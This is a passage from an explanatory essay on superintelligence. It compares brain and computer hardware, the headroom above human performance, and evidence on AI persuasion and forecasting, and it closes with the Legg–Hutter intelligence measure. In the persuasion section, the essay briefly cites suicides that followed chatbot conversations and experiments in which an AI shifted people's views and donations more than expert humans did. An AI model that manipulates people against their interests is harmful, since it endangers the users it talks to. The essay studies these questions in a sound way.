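If a brain runs on 20 watts and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it spends 20 ÷ 10¹⁵ = 2×10⁻¹⁴ joules on each. Erdil gives the H100 about the same number of operations and a power draw of 700 watts, which comes to 7×10⁻¹³ joules each. The brain is therefore 35 times as efficient. But the result changes completely across Carlsmith's range:

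| Assumed operations per second in the brain | Joules per operation, brain | Joules per operation, H100 | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2×10⁻¹² | 7×10⁻¹³ | The chip, by a factor of 3 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2×10⁻¹⁴ | 7×10⁻¹³ | The brain, by a factor of 35 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2×10⁻¹⁶ | 7×10⁻¹³ | The brain, by a factor of 3,500 |

The H100 came out in 2022, and newer chips are more efficient. Even a chip ten times as efficient as the H100 would be less efficient than the brain in the bottom two rows, so our uncertainty about the brain affects this comparison more than the choice of chip does.

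The 20-watt figure is also debatable. Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston (2013) report in *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* that signalling takes 20 to 60 per cent of the brain's energy. If we counted only the lowest share, 4 watts, as computation, the brain would be nearly twice as energy-efficient as the H100 even in the top row, though it would then be fair to subtract the chip's overheads too.

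Energy efficiency may not matter much to the comparison. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* notes that birds fly very efficiently per calorie, but a plane gets from New York to London much faster because jet fuel is easy to get. Cannell himself estimates that running a brain-sized network on GPUs would take about 1 kilowatt. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost under $900 a year, much less than a salary.

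### Memory

Researchers usually estimate the brain's storage by assuming that it keeps memories in the strengths of its synapses. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) multiplies 10¹⁴ synapses by 5 bits each, which gives 5×10¹⁴ bits, or roughly 50 to 60 terabytes. The paper calls this a vast overestimate, because the calculation assumes that any combination of strengths would make a working brain.

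Estimating how much information a person takes in gives a very different figure. Zheng and Meister argue that people use information from their surroundings at only about 10 bits a second. Over 80 years that adds up to 2.5×10¹⁰ bits, or 3 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap phone. This leaves out what the genes supply and anything the brain absorbs without our noticing. The two figures differ by a factor of 20,000, and the true value could be almost anywhere between them.

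A few ordinary hard drives could hold even the larger amount, but using it quickly is harder. Cannell calculates that reading 10¹⁵ bits from memory chips 3 centimetres away takes about 3,000 joules, so a GPU system that did this 100 times a second would need 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids most of this energy use because its synapses both store the information and do the computing.

Computers are far better than humans at exact recall. The world record for memorising binary digits in five minutes is 1,467, which is less than 200 bytes.

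### Input and output

The figure of 10 bits a second is surprisingly low and depends on what counts as information. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits a second. Expert typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they type random letters.

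Zheng and Meister find similar rates when people don't have to move much. A record-holder for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. It has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Some other rates in the paper are higher, including 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so "about 10" is only a rough guide.

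The senses take in far more information than behaviour uses. Each of the 6 million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, for a total of 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister put the ratio of sensory input to behaviour at about 100 million, and say that nobody has explained it.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, stresses that the low figure covers only distinctions that affect the task, such as which key someone presses but not how hard they press it. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks but thinks that including unconscious ones, such as walking, could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Zheng and Meister reply to a related objection, that we absorb a lot from our surroundings unconsciously,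 with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted, but the narrower range of angles amounted to only about 2 bits of information. The experiment is a good answer to the objection about learning, but it doesn't address unconscious tasks such as walking.

By the same measure, a language model that writes 20 words a second produces about 100 bits a second, ten times the typist's rate. The machine's advantage is much larger in reading. Genewein and colleagues note that current models can take in several books in seconds. But output rates don't show how valuable the output is. For example, a mathematician who works for ten years and then announces that a conjecture is false has produced one bit.

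### Copying and learning

Nobody can copy a brain, so there is no human figure to compare with a machine's. Genewein and colleagues list lossless copying among the advantages of digital intelligence. Developers can duplicate a program and everything it has learned, pause it, restore it from a backup or move it to a better computer. Identical copies can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their networks. Bostrom similarly pointed out in 2009 that each new copy starts with all the knowledge its predecessors had accumulated.

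The nearest human equivalent to copying a model is teaching. Cannell estimates that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, contains about 10¹² bits. A network connection that carries 10 billion bits a second could copy them in 100 seconds. A lecturer speaking at 13 bits a second, the rate Zheng and Meister give for a comfortable presentation, would need about 2,400 years to convey the same amount. Teaching doesn't require passing on every detail of a brain, but the difference is still enormous, and human effort can't reduce it by much.

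The brain does best at learning from limited data. Cannell estimates that GPT-3 trained on about 100 billion words, while an older person has experienced about 10 billion. He gets the human figure by assuming five words a second for 64 years, with no time for silence or sleep. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would reach only 700 million in that time, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's total. People also learn from sight, touch and conversation, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to a better learning method.

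Cannell thinks that machines can now master the board game Go in roughly as many games as humans need, counting only games actually played. He estimates that a professional plays 40,000 games in a career and that DeepMind's AlphaZero reached champion level after about the same number. But he describes its training as 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, which is 400 million positions, not the 4 million he uses. At his own rate of 100 positions a game, AlphaZero needed about 4 million games, or 100 times the professional's total. Carlsmith reports a similar figure of 4.9 million games for the related program AlphaGo Zero.

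The comparison is closer in vision. By 2021, a program could match trained people at labelling ImageNet photographs after seeing about 100 labelled examples of each category, although it went through them several times. People also come to the test with decades of visual experience, which Cannell puts at about a billion images (one a second for 32 years), few of them labelled.

### Landauer's bound

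Brains and computers can also be compared with the limits that physics sets on both. The limit that comes up most often in this debate is Landauer's bound, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information.

Erasing a bit means resetting it to, say, 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The laws of physics don't let the lost distinction simply vanish, so it has to end up in the surroundings as heat. The minimum is

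*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules. Twenty watts would therefore pay for about 7×10²¹ erasures a second, which is the reasoning behind Carlsmith's limit method.

If the brain spends 2×10⁻¹⁴ joules on each operation, it uses about 7 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. The number of bits erased per operation varies, so a perfect computer could be more or less than 7 million times as efficient as the brain. Adding two 8-bit numbers and discarding them turns 16 bits into about 8, so it erases about 8. A computer that kept the original numbers would not have to erase any, and such a "reversible" computer has no minimum energy per operation. Practical circuits, however, erase many intermediate results for each answer. *The Brain is Not Close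 to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, puts the minimum for multiplying two 8-bit numbers at less than 16 erasures. At 16 erasures per operation, the brain uses about 400,000 times the minimum.

The bound can also be misleading if we treat it as an estimate. In *Upper Limit on the Thermodynamic Information Content of an Action Potential*, Street (2020) applies it to a single nerve impulse and finds that the impulse could process up to 3.4×10¹¹ bits, but Zheng and Meister report that the next neuron receives about 2 bits.

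### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Cannell argues that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional computer could be with the same power, size and experience. He rejects Landauer's minimum as a practical standard because a switch that used so little energy would give the wrong answer almost half the time. A reliable switch needs up to 50 times as much energy.

He then estimates how much power the brain's work should require. He treats each synapse as an analogue device that multiplies to about 8-bit precision, which takes roughly 100,000 charged particles. All the synapses together would use between 0.1 and 1 watt, and sending signals along the brain's wiring would use about the same amount. He puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts, which would be within roughly a factor of ten of the minimum for a machine of its kind.

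On this view the brain is slow because running faster would use more energy. An equivalent machine that ran 1,000 times faster would need about 10 kilowatts, and one that ran a million times faster would need 10 megawatts and be hotter than the surface of the sun. Cannell thinks a large memory with a slow clock is more useful to a learner than a small memory with a fast one.

If he is right, engineers will have made most of the possible improvements in conventional hardware by the time they match the brain, which leaves less room for a sudden leap beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of such a leap, had estimated that the brain uses about a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum.

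The reply to Cannell disputes each part of the energy calculation. Representing a bit reliably does take more energy, but a computer could recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Multiplication doesn't have to be analogue, and the digital minimum for an 8-bit multiplication is under 0.32 electronvolts (a unit of energy suited to single particles), compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's method. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, because a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

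Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit as heat, and that nobody knows whether reversible computers will be practical. When another commenter objected that "near thermodynamic limits" sounds like a much stronger claim, he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

Cannell's wiring estimate may be too high even for conventional machines. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that an Ethernet cable can carry 10 billion bits a second each way over 100 metres, using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's 100 for reliable signals. The example shows that his figure isn't a physical limit, but not that a brain could do better, because the cable is far too thick to fit in a skull or a chip.

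Other commenters doubted Cannell's argument about heat. He says that a brain one-tenth as wide would reach about 1,180 kelvin, but his formula assumes that heat leaves only by radiating from the surface. Pumped fluid could carry the heat to a larger radiator elsewhere, as blood does in people.

The critics seem right about the physics. Their objections leave Cannell with a narrower claim, that the brain is hard to beat for a device made roughly as brains are and limited to 10 or 20 watts. But an AI has no such limit. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as 5 million brains at 20 watts each, so it could waste most of that power and still have plenty left.

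### Limits that apply to any machine

Genewein and colleagues list several physical limits besides Landauer's. The speed of light caps how fast information can travel, Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound caps how much information fits in a given space with a given amount of energy. These limits are far away. Bremermann's limit is about 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram of matter, so a machine could be a trillion trillion times as fast as the brain and still be far below it.

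More ordinary limits would probably matter sooner. Experiments take time, and building things takes time and materials. Measurements have finite precision, some mathematical problems need impractical amounts of computation, and others have no general method of solution. Genewein and colleagues admit that we can't tell from any of this whether an ASI could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing.

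Physical limits are more stable benchmarks than human baselines because they are the same for everybody and will not change as technology improves, but they measure efficiency rather than intelligence. A chip that only erased random bits at Landauer's minimum would score perfectly for efficiency but have no intelligence.

### The brain as an anchor for forecasts

Forecasters have used the brain's computing power as a benchmark for decades. Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both asked when affordable hardware would match the brain. They knew that software mattered too, but Moravec considered computing power the "pacing factor". In his 1998 paper, Bostrom expected computers to reach 10¹⁴ operations a second between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024.

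Hardware reached the brain's estimated computing power roughly when expected. Carlsmith notes that by 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could do 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do 4×10¹⁷, which exceeds almost all estimates for the brain. But nobody had a program that would make Fugaku think like a person.

The older forecasts left out training, which was a large omission. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, therefore asked when it would be affordable to train a sufficiently capable system. One simple version of her approach multiplies the brain's computing power by the length of an upbringing. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to 10²⁴ operations. Carlsmith's range for the brain's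 computing power gives totals from 10²² to 10²⁶. Cotra also considered much larger estimates, including one based on all the computation that evolution might have needed.

Cotra's 2020 report put the median date for AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution at around 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040, though her estimate of the brain's computing power had not changed much. This suggests that the forecast depended at least as much on how efficiently developers would use their computers, which keeps changing. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier has fallen by about two-thirds every year. At that rate, a task that today takes as much computation as the brain performs would take less than a fifty-thousandth of that in ten years.

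An estimate of the brain's computing power can at best mark the human level, because the human brain is the only device whose computing power and general ability we can both estimate. Multiplying that figure doesn't show how much computing power a superintelligence would need. A computer with 10¹⁸ operations a second has the power of 1,000 brains at Carlsmith's central estimate, but it might run 1,000 ordinary minds or one very large network whose abilities nobody can predict.

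Comparisons between brains give little reason to expect that more hardware means better thinking. By Cannell's figures, an elephant has about 250 billion neurons and a person has about 80 billion, while a long-finned pilot whale has nearly twice as many neurons as a person in the neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with reasoning. John von Neumann was an exceptional mathematician, but his brain presumably used about as much power as an ordinary person's. Bostrom suspected that better architecture and learning methods, though harder to predict, might matter more than processing power and memory.

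So a machine can exceed the brain's hardware figures without thinking better, as Fugaku did. Machines below those figures can still think better in some respects. For example, a laptop running a good chess program beats the world champion while doing far fewer than 10¹⁵ operations a second.

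## How much room there is above human performance

A laptop can beat the world chess champion only because the champion doesn't play perfectly. If people already did a task perfectly, no machine could do it better. A task's headroom is P(*t*) − H(*t*), where P(*t*) is the highest possible score on task *t* and H(*t*) is the best human score. No machine can beat the human record by more than the headroom.

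Noughts and crosses leaves no room above human performance. A careful adult who knows the game never loses, so a superintelligence could at best draw against one. It could move faster, and it wouldn't lose concentration in its ten-thousandth game, but it couldn't play better than an attentive adult. Candy Land, an American children's board game, leaves no room for a different reason. Players draw cards that determine their moves, so nobody can be better at it than anyone else.

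A machine cannot be better than humans at everything if even one task leaves no room above human performance. So no machine can meet Good's definition if noughts and crosses counts as an intellectual activity. A definition that says "virtually all" avoids this problem. A more exact one would require a machine to be at least as good as the best humans at every task, and far better wherever there is enough headroom.

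One could also measure how much of the headroom a machine has used. If M(*t*) is its score, the proportion is

(M(*t*) − H(*t*)) / (P(*t*) − H(*t*))

If the best human gets 95 marks out of 100 and a machine gets 99, the machine leads by only 4 marks but has used four-fifths of the headroom. For noughts and crosses the formula divides by zero, which is reasonable, since nothing can play that game at a superhuman level. The main difficulty is that nobody knows P(*t*) for most interesting tasks.

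### Headroom in forecasting and chess

Forecasting has some headroom, but chance limits it. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

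The first part is irreducible error, which remains even when the forecaster gives the true probability. The second part is the forecaster's own mistake. If the true chance is 60 per cent and someone says 70 per cent, their expected score is 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25. A perfect forecaster would still score 0.24.

In practice, *q* depends on what a forecaster could find out. A candidate may seem to have a 60 per cent chance of winning an election to someone who has read the polls, and a 95 per cent chance to someone who understands the voters much better. We therefore can't work out the irreducible error just from how well today's forecasters do.

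Daniel Reeves thinks most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he describes a study he co-wrote on American football, baseball and film revenues. In that study, prediction markets, where people bet on events, were only slightly more accurate than simple statistical models. He expects AI to become at most slightly superhuman at forecasting but wildly superhuman at most other things.

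The blogger Scott Alexander is more optimistic about forecasting. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top*, he argues that sport is a misleading example because leagues use salary caps and similar rules to keep results uncertain. In Reeves's sports data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than answering 50 per cent every time. Professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, beat that baseline by 0.13, mostly on geopolitical questions, so skill already makes about three times as much difference there.

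Alexander then makes three guesses at the ceiling, on a scale where the average person scores about 0, professional forecasters 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and someone who always knew the outcome 100. If AI improved on the best humans by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, it would reach 56. If it improved by as much as the best team improved on ordinary professionals, it would reach 65. An analogy with chess gives 85. To show what these scores mean, he imagines a market that gives a 50 per cent chance to something that will happen. The three AIs would on average put the chance at 54, 56 and 62 per cent. He admits that the arithmetic is rough, and analogies can't establish where the limit is. But his figures show that an AI could forecast far better than everyone else and still be very uncertain about the future.

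Chess has more headroom, and handicaps give a minimum for it. When a program first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have given humans the advantage again. According to Alexander, programs can now give up about 2.4 pawns, so the best human play must be at least that far from perfect. Handicaps show the size of the gap better than ordinary results do, because a program only slightly better than the champion might still win every match.

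### The universality argument

The physicist David Deutsch holds that human minds can in principle understand anything that can be understood. If he is right, there is no headroom in *what* people can understand, only in how quickly they understand it and how much they can remember. The argument has five steps:

1. Some computers are universal, meaning that with enough time and memory they can carry out any computation that any other computer can.
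2. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper is universal in this sense.
3. Understanding something is a kind of computation.
4. So a person with enough time and memory could understand anything that any mind could.
5. A machine could therefore surpass people only in speed and memory.

The first step is a standard result in computer science, and the second is true if we ignore boredom and death. The third is controversial, but even if we accept it, the fourth does not follow, because people can carry out a computation without understanding what it is about. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Someone who worked through a chess program by hand would eventually find the right move, but might not know why it was right.

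An old desktop computer is universal too, but it contains no knowledge of physics until someone gives it a suitable program. The argument therefore needs the extra premise that the human way of forming explanations is universal. Deutsch believes this, and calls people "universal explainers", but it is a conjecture about minds that does not follow from the universality of computers.

The best evidence for the universality conjecture is what people have achieved. Chimpanzees could never build a rocket, however long they tried, whereas it is hard to name anything useful that a superintelligence could do and humanity never could. But that difficulty may only reflect our own limits, since chimpanzees couldn't have named rockets either. Defenders of universality can reply that human language, unlike anything chimpanzees have, lets us describe problems we can't solve. That is true, but being able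 to describe a problem doesn't mean we could eventually solve it.

Another objection is that some people seem unable to learn quantum physics, and it is suspicious that the threshold for understanding everything should fall within the human range. Defenders answer that slower learners could learn it with enough time and good teachers. They add that if the threshold were much lower, an earlier species would have crossed it and invented science first. This second argument explains why humans would be close to the threshold if there is one, but it is not evidence that one exists.

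"Enough time and memory" is also a large assumption, since working through a long program by hand could take millions of years. Many generations could divide the work, but then no individual would understand all of it. The four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map, is a small-scale example. Mathematicians proved it in 1976 by using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. People understand the strategy of the proof, but hardly anyone has followed every case. Paper can store the details, but a reader can think about only a few at once, so more paper may not help with an idea that makes sense only to someone who can consider thousands of parts together.

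Good and Bostrom define superintelligence by performance, so a machine that surpassed humans only in speed and memory could still qualify. Whether a huge difference in speed amounts to a difference in kind is therefore less important. If the universality argument works, it limits how superintelligence could differ from us, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

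Hassabis's objection to Goldfeder and colleagues comes from a public disagreement in December 2025 with one of them, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun. Hassabis called brains "extremely general". LeCun and his co-authors answer that real brains can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. They think we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

Simple arithmetic shows how small the fraction is. A rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 50 yes-or-no facts has to cover 2⁵⁰ combinations. Writing it out takes about 10¹⁵ bits, roughly twice the largest figure for the brain's memory that Zheng and Meister consider. Nearly all such rules lack a pattern that would allow a much shorter description.

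LeCun is right that people can't learn most functions, but no machine can either. With 300 facts, the rule would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. A superintelligence could surpass people only on functions with enough of a pattern for a physical machine to learn, but too complicated for people. Neither side has estimated how many useful functions of that kind exist, and that number determines how far a machine could surpass us.

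### Better equipment or better thinking

According to a related argument from 2026, machines will outperform people because they are better equipped, not because they are more intelligent. Researchers expect AI to surpass us because of faster processing, larger memories and instant copying, but on this view none of these is a new way of thinking. The result would be "super-equipped intelligence", which would make familiar human mistakes faster and on a larger scale.

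The argument that only equipment can improve depends on the claim that there are exactly eight ways for a mind to deal with conflicting demands and limited resources. On this view, a mind that uses all eight well can't become more intelligent, and anything a machine produced that nobody could explain to humans even in principle would be noise rather than intelligence.

The limit of eight rests mainly on the difficulty of imagining a ninth, which is weak evidence. The claim about noise is wrong if a machine can make a chess move that is too complicated for anyone to understand but still wins the game. The distinction between equipment and intelligence is also less clear than it looks. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so if extra memory and processing are only equipment, humans may differ from chimpanzees only in equipment.

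### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more testable claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to far outperform people, as it does in chess, in "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks". They attribute its advantage in chess to speed, which they consider irrelevant in most areas. In many other areas, they think irreducible error is high and "human performance is essentially near that limit".

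They give two examples. They predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They make the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They admit it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated probabilities in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

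They also claim that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people working with AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, objects that this is true by definition, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. The reply's main counterexample to the claim about human limits is protein structure prediction, where accuracy had levelled off at about 40 per cent before AlphaFold reached about 90. This shows that a long plateau in human science need not be a natural limit, although it doesn't compare a brain with a machine, because the earlier predictions also came from computer programs.

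### The evidence on persuasion

The best test of AI persuasion so far is a set of four experiments run from October 2025 to May 2026. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

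The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers later gave 43 of the debaters access to the AI that had beaten them, so they could practise against it and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
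|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters only with the AI from the second experiment. The small benefit of coaching could be due to chance. In the first two experiments, the researchers estimated the average effect of each human persuader. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI, so there was apparently plenty of room above human performance.

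Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

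This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The slowed-down AI tied with the experts, as we would expect if experts were close to the limit for short, slow messages, though a different AI strategy might still have beaten them. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think speed rarely matters outside tasks like chess. Here it mattered a great deal, and a real campaign would have no reason to slow its AI down.

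However, the experiments don't meet the condition about self-interest. Changing one's mind about a policy requires no personal sacrifice. The fourth experiment did involve money, since participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected an earlier test with a £20 bonus, partly because people often give to charity voluntarily, and a £1 bonus is an even less convincing test of whether AI can make people act against their own interests.

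*AI is Not Normal Technology* points to suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. If the chatbots contributed to these deaths, they influenced people to act against their own interests in the most serious way. But individual cases can't show that AI is better at influencing people than a trained person would be.

The experiments also didn't test teams or people with tools. The debaters voted together on which proposals to use, but each wrote alone, with copying and pasting disabled. The effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared for both.

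### The evidence on forecasting

AI forecasters improved faster than the forecasting organisations expected. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Metaculus users gave a 15 per cent chance that an AI would win the summer tournament, but when it ended on 5 September, AIs came first, second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

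Luck matters a lot over fifty questions, and only two of the ten best humans in the spring were also in the top ten partway through the summer. The AI companies entered specialised systems that search for evidence and combine several forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that an ordinary model that Metaculus entered in the spring ranked only 33rd. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with Preseen describes tournament successes as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. He thinks AI's main advantage is that it can do a week of his research in half an hour. As in persuasion, AI's advantage seems to be volume and speed, which Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect to matter much in forecasting.

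A larger comparison gives a similar result but has its own problems. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that an AI system had ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms. These questions often require judgement about one-off events. AI may have an advantage on the benchmark's other questions, which involve looking up a lot of data. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, disputed the claim. According to *The Copier Line*, it objected that the human scores dated from July 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving.

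Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions, so the model may have done little more than copy them. A system that copies a good market can match skilled humans without showing that it is possible to do better than them. In a Financial Times test on US interest rates, an AI did as well as the market but no better.

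*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another AI system, provides better evidence of headroom. The system did worse than the consensus in heavily traded prediction markets, but an average of the two did better than the consensus alone. If the markets had already been as accurate as possible, adding the AI's forecasts could not have helped. Preseen's co-founder also turned $35 into about $1.9 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. We are more likely to hear about gamblers who succeed, but it would be hard to make that much money if market prices were always close to the limit of accuracy.

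None of this refutes the forecasting prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. The Metaculus Cup covers many subjects besides geopolitics, and their prediction emphasized teams of people with tools. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* stresses that its method combines the forecasts of a diverse, trained group, and says that leading AI companies have not accepted its invitation to compete. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI also seems to be worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

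Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't *meaningfully* outperform people, so their prediction is compatible with AI matching human performance. They do not seem to have published a reply to either the persuasion experiments or the tournament results. Alexander thinks the test will come over the next year or two. AI should level off at or slightly above the best human scores if humans are close to the limit, and keep improving if they aren't. He estimates that AI gains about 0.9 points a month on his scale. At that rate, a system that matched the professionals' score of 35 would need almost two years to reach 56, the lowest of his three ceilings, but it would pass the best human team, at 40 to 50, well before then.

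## Scales of intelligence defined by mathematics

Alexander had to guess how good a forecaster could be, because nobody knows the best possible score in forecasting or in most other tasks. A mathematical definition of intelligence could remove the guesswork by fixing the top of the scale, and every level below it, without reference to people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both now work at Google DeepMind, made the best-known attempt in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions of human intelligence, mostly from psychologists, and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of it mathematically.

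### The Legg–Hutter measure

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment responds to the actions with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins each round, and the player wins them by guessing how many will land heads. The best strategy with fair coins is to guess one head every time, but a good player will eventually notice if the coins are biased and switch. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, puzzle or test can take this form.

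They include every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as its total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments. They measure simplicity by *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a small *K*, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long string of random digits has a large *K*, because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. The weight of an environment is 2⁻ᴷ, which is the chance of writing its shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit. An agent's score is then

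Υ = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × *V*

where *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and the sum covers all environments.

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 4 and 6 bits:

| Shortest program | Weight | AI's reward | Human's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | 0.258 | 0.270 |

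The human scores only slightly higher overall. The AI does much worse in the two more complex environments, but together these have less than a quarter of the total weight.

The measure would rightly give a very low score to a narrow machine such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, because chess is only one of infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher, because it could learn a little in almost any environment.

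Speed, however, doesn't affect the score. The agent and the environment take turns, and the agent can take as long as it needs. An exact copy of a person running 1,000 times faster would choose the same actions as the original and get the same score, so Bostrom's speed superintelligence would not be superintelligent on this scale. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out efficiency, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument for ignoring brain size but a less convincing one for ignoring time, since most people would rank Aaronson's fast Einstein above the original.

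### AIXI and the top of the scale

The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had already defined. In every round, AIXI considers all the environments it might be in and weights each one by its simplicity and by how well it fits what has happened so far. It then works out where every possible course of action could lead and takes the action with the highest expected reward. In the coin game, AIXI would begin with some weight on fair coins and some on each kind of bias, and shift the weights as the results came in.

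Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute *K* in general. Proving that a 50-bit program is the shortest description of something would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those would still be running after a year, and no general method can tell whether a running program will eventually print the right answer or never stop. We can therefore find shorter and shorter descriptions without knowing whether we have reached the shortest. Even if *K* were computable, AIXI's other calculations would be too long to carry out.

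Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing agents on a large random sample of environments. Legg and Veness worked on this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), though they admitted that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward".

AIXI still matters to the debate about superintelligence because it gives the scale a definite top. Genewein and colleagues call this ideal Universal AI and treat it as the endpoint of a continuum that includes AGI and ASI. But we don't know how far below the endpoint people are. Legg and Hutter expect humans to do well in extremely simple environments but say it is hard to know how they would do in more complex ones. Much of the brain specialises in processing sensory information, so they wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms.

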